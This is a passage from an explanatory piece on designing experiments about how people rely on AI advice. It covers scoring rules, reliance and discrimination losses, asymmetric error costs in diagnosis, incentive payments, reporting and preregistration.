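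A sensible decision can also turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain has decided sensibly even if the day stays dry. When participants lack the information to choose well, Hullman and colleagues accept a randomized experiment as evidence that AI advice made answers better or worse, but not as evidence that people were foolish to follow it. The film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues have this limit. Johnson came closer to the standard by showing participants the true diagnoses during practice.

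People outside the laboratory often don't know how accurate an AI is, so telling participants makes an experiment less realistic. Researchers who want to preserve that uncertainty can instead ask participants how likely the AI is to be right, and judge their decisions against their own beliefs. They should pay participants for their answers using a *proper scoring rule*, under which nobody can expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs.

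Suppose a participant thinks the AI has a 70 percent chance of being right, and her penalty is the squared distance between her estimate and the outcome (1 if the AI is right, 0 if it is wrong). If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 1, it is 0.30, so she does better to report her true estimate. If the penalty were the plain distance, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would do better to exaggerate. The squared rule is harder to explain, and participants who don't understand it may not respond to it as intended.

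### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A person can lose money by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that her final decision a matches the AI's recommendation when that recommendation differs from her own first answer:

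$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y_{AI} \mid y_{AI} \neq y_H\,]$$

Here y_AI is the AI's recommendation and y_H is the person's first answer. The researcher then compares four average payoffs.

| Symbol | Average payoff of |
|---|---|
| B | The participants' actual decisions |
| R∅ | Always following the AI or always keeping the first answer, whichever pays more |
| R | The best choice in each case, given the information available |
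| R_m(γ) | The best choices by someone who must follow the AI as often as the participant did |

The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m(\gamma)}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m(\gamma) - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Both are shares of the most a person could gain by choosing case by case instead of always going with the better of the two. The usual measure of overreliance instead counts every wrong recommendation a person accepts, even when accepting it was a sensible bet.

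The distinction can change what a researcher recommends. After an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, because they needed to know which answers to doubt.

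Guo and colleagues' reanalysis probably overstates the discrimination loss. When every question is different, the data can't show how often the AI is right on a given kind of question. They therefore calculated R as if the ideal decision-maker already knew who was right on each question, which no participant could have known. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

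They also reanalysed an earlier study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan. The AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of both sets of answers would barely have beaten the AI alone, so no explanation could have produced a large joint gain. Researchers can discover this limit in a pilot study before they pay for the full experiment.

The same calculation shows how much more participants can earn by using advice carefully. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, ideal use of its advice would raise accuracy to 85 percent, and participants make 40 decisions, earning 10 pence for each correct one. Someone who uses the advice ideally earns only 20 pence more over the session than someone who copies every answer. Hullman and colleagues note that bonuses will often seem ineffective when using the available information well is worth so little.

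### When missing a disease costs four times as much

The best rate of following an AI also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose that missing a disease costs 4 points and a false alarm costs 1. If the probability of disease is p, calling a patient healthy costs 4p on average and calling her ill costs 1 − p. It is better to call her ill when

$$4p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 20\%$$

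If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Doctors can also work backwards from a threshold to how bad one error is relative to the other. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

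In a hypothetical experiment, a participant and an AI disagree about the diagnosis of 100 patients. The participant can tell which of three groups each patient belongs to, and she knows the probability of disease in each group.

| First answer | AI's advice | Patients | Actually ill | Best choice, equal costs | Best choice, 4-to-1 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Ill | 40 | 12 (30%) | Keep first answer | Follow the AI |
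| Ill | Healthy | 40 | 4 (10%) | Follow the AI | Follow the AI |
| Ill | Healthy | 20 | 12 (60%) | Keep first answer | Keep first answer |

She should follow the AI in 40 percent of disagreements when both kinds of error carry the same penalty, and in 80 percent when a missed disease carries four times the penalty of a false alarm. The next table gives the total penalty for several strategies.

| How often she follows the AI | Missed diseases | False alarms | Total, equal costs | Total, 4-to-1 costs |
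|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 | 44 | 56 | 92 |
| 40%, in the second row of cases only | 16 | 8 | **24** | 72 |
| 80%, in the first two rows | 4 | 36 | 40 | **52** |
| Always | 16 | 28 | 44 | 92 |

A researcher who knows only that a participant followed the AI 80 percent of the time can't tell whether that was too often, because 80 percent was twice the best rate under equal costs and exactly the best rate under 4-to-1 costs.

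Following the AI at the right rate does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose the participant follows the AI in 80 percent of disagreements, chosen at random. With 4-to-1 penalties, she loses 92 points on average, the same as if she had always or never followed the AI. Her reliance loss is 0, because someone who followed the AI equally often could lose only 52 points, the lowest possible total. Her discrimination loss is (92 − 52)/(92 − 52), or 1, so she has missed the whole benefit of choosing case by case.

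If the penalties are equal, the same behaviour is diagnosed differently. Random choices then bring a total penalty of 46.4 points. For someone who must follow the AI 80 times, the lowest possible penalty is 36 points, reached by following it in the last two rows and half of the first. Without that constraint, the lowest possible penalty is 24 points, and always following the AI brings 44. The reliance loss is therefore (36 − 24)/(44 − 24), or 0.60, and the discrimination loss is (46.4 − 36)/(44 − 24), or 0.52.

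When missed disease is given more weight relative to false alarms, people should be more willing to accept advice that a patient is ill and less willing to accept advice that she is healthy, so the added weight does not always justify more reliance. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes the same pattern for an expert when a missed disease counts three times as much as a false alarm. If the participant and the AI swapped answers in the first row of the example, the best rate of following the AI would fall from 80 to 40 percent as the weight on missed disease rose.

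Researchers who study stakes should report missed diseases and false alarms separately, and set the bonus to penalize them in the proportions that the story implies. Johnson told one group that the illness was life-threatening but based the bonus on overall accuracy, which counts both errors equally. Participants who took the story seriously could have had good reason to answer differently from those who wanted the bonus.

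### Groups, payments and questions

A test of whether an AI helps should include a group without the AI, paid under the same rule as the group with it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, a bonus and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot so much that the chatbot's benefit disappeared. Groups paid under the same rule may still earn different amounts. If each right answer pays 10 pence and the AI is good, people who have it will earn more, and lowering their rate to equalize earnings would confound the effect of the AI with the effect of the pay rate. This design requires an extra group. Researchers can avoid that by using the first answers in a two-step design as the baseline, but the Vienna experiment suggests that this is less reliable.

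Before recruiting anyone, researchers should calculate what participants would earn under different strategies, such as copying every answer, working alone, guessing, and checking only doubtful cases. This calculation takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet and would have exposed the copying loophole in Holstein and colleagues' scheme. It would also show when a bonus is likely to run out. Paying a fixed amount for each right answer avoids that problem and is easy to explain, but it can't reproduce a job in which only performance above a target counts.

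To learn whether money or a frightening story changes reliance, researchers need to vary them separately. Johnson's experiment could have had four groups, combining a mild or severe illness with a small or large bonus, and the same accuracy target in all four. This need not take more people if the question is only whether each change matters on average. About 200 participants across the four groups give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4 standard deviations due to either the bonus or the story. Researchers need about 800 for the same chance of detecting that the bonus's effect differs by 0.4 standard deviations between the two stories. Those who recruit fewer should not treat a failure to detect this interaction as evidence that money and stories work independently.

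Researchers should also check that participants felt the stakes, using more specific questions than Johnson's about the task's importance. For example, asking a participant how much she expected to lose through one more error shows whether she understood the pay rule. Such questions can themselves affect behaviour, as the confidence question may have done in the film experiments. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking after the last decision, though the answers then rely on memory, or avoid it by asking a separate group, which requires more participants.

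A single pair of descriptions can't show whether a kind of wording matters, because any effect may come from one odd phrase. To test whether human-like language raises trust, researchers should write several human-like descriptions and several plain ones that give the same facts, then randomly assign each participant to read one. With 400 participants and four versions of each kind, each version has only 50 readers, too few to judge it alone. But comparing the average for each kind still uses all 400, and a result that depends on one version is easier to spot.

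The published paper should include the exact words that participants read, screenshots, the full payment rule and the actual payments. It should also include what people were told about the AI's accuracy, how often the AI was right on the cases they saw, and whether they received feedback. Reporting this takes almost no effort, yet Hullman and colleagues could not tell from four of the 39 papers whether participants had enough information to choose well, or from seven whether pay was flat.

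For decisions with two possible answers, three percentages reveal a great deal. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that people followed and their final accuracy together determine how much right and wrong advice they accepted. As shares of all decisions,

$$\text{right advice followed} = \frac{\text{AI accuracy} + \text{share followed} + \text{final accuracy} - 1}{2}$$

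In the invented example with 20 hotel reviews, Anna's AI was right 70 percent of the time. She followed 90 percent of its advice, or 18 recommendations, and finished with 70 percent accuracy. According to the formula, she followed correct advice on 65 percent of the reviews, or 13, so the other five recommendations she followed were wrong. Ben had the same final accuracy but followed only 60 percent of the advice. According to the formula, he followed ten correct recommendations and two wrong ones.

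Researchers should also report how uncertain their averages are, because people can beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its recommendations picked at random has an 18 percent chance of being more accurate than the AI.

### Deciding on the measures in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before collecting the data. It is especially useful here because researchers have many measures to choose from. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in just 22 experiments. Interventions had positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Some of that disagreement could come from differences in the measures rather than the interventions.

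A researcher who tests five independent measures at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect when none exists. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists optional stopping, switching outcomes and selective reporting among the practices that produced false positives in research on people, and warns that studies with AI systems as participants are open to the same problems. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) compares the field to psychology before the mid-2010s, when small samples and flexible analysis were common. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, only 36 percent of the repeats produced a statistically significant result.

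A useful preregistration for a study of AI advice would name one main measure of reliance, with its denominator, and state how the researchers will treat participants who have no relevant cases. It would also specify the rules for excluding participants and how the analysis will account for repeated answers from the same person. Preregistration doesn't ensure that the planned analysis is sound, and it reduces flexibility somewhat, though researchers can still report unplanned analyses if they label them.

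### What a bonus cannot reproduce

One objection to using bonuses is that a few pounds can't stand in for professional responsibility. A doctor may have to justify overruling an AI to colleagues or a court, may hope to share the blame if she follows it, and also cares about the patient. Some of these pressures could push her towards the AI and others away from it, and a larger bonus adds none of them. Hullman and colleagues write that extrapolating from an experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith". A bonus experiment can still show how people respond when a right answer is worth more to them, but researchers should not treat its numbers as predictions for hospitals.

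Recruiting professionals makes the skills and habits in a study more realistic, but does less for the consequences. Researchers can't let a patient go untreated to see whether a doctor notices the AI's mistake. If they use old cases with known outcomes, the doctor knows that nobody will be harmed. If they observe real decisions, the stakes are real, but the right answer may be unknown and the hospital may not allow them to withhold the AI at random. METR could combine real work with random assignment because the tasks were mostly software fixes and improvements, and even then many programmers came to avoid the trial. In other fields, researchers could reduce a donation to charity when a participant answers wrongly, which would give participants a small, real responsibility for someone else, though the stakes would still be far lower than in a medical error.

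Some researchers create stakes by deceiving participants about pay. In one study that Kaur and colleagues cite, participants were told that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, but everyone received it. Johnson also paid everyone. This is kind to those who did badly, but crowd workers who take part in many studies may learn to doubt the rules. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that everybody will get the full bonus has only 70 percent of the intended incentive to answer well. That doubt would weaken the incentive even in later studies that pay exactly as promised.

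An honest payment rule can leave unlucky or less able participants with low pay. The simplest fix is a decent guaranteed payment with the bonus on top, which leaves the value of each right answer unchanged. Topping up only the lowest earners is cheaper, but participants who know about the top-up and expect to need it have no reason to try harder. Kaur and colleagues also warn that very large bonuses or harsh penalties can put undue pressure on people who depend on the income.

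A standard payment scheme would make studies easier to compare, but it won't suit every question. Paying people for accuracy makes no sense when researchers want to know what they value, and it could hide how people behave in jobs where nobody rewards them for checking. One compromise is to include a standard condition, such as a fixed amount per right answer, alongside the scheme that fits the question. That takes more participants, so small research teams may have to choose one or the other.

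Specifying the task completely can also remove what made it interesting. In the election example, Hullman and colleagues consider charging participants to vote and telling them that their vote won't affect the result. The best decision is then never to vote. The researchers would be measuring who understood the instructions, which has little to do with why people vote. If they want to study people's own reasons, they can leave those reasons open and describe what participants do, as long as they don't grade the choices as good or bad.
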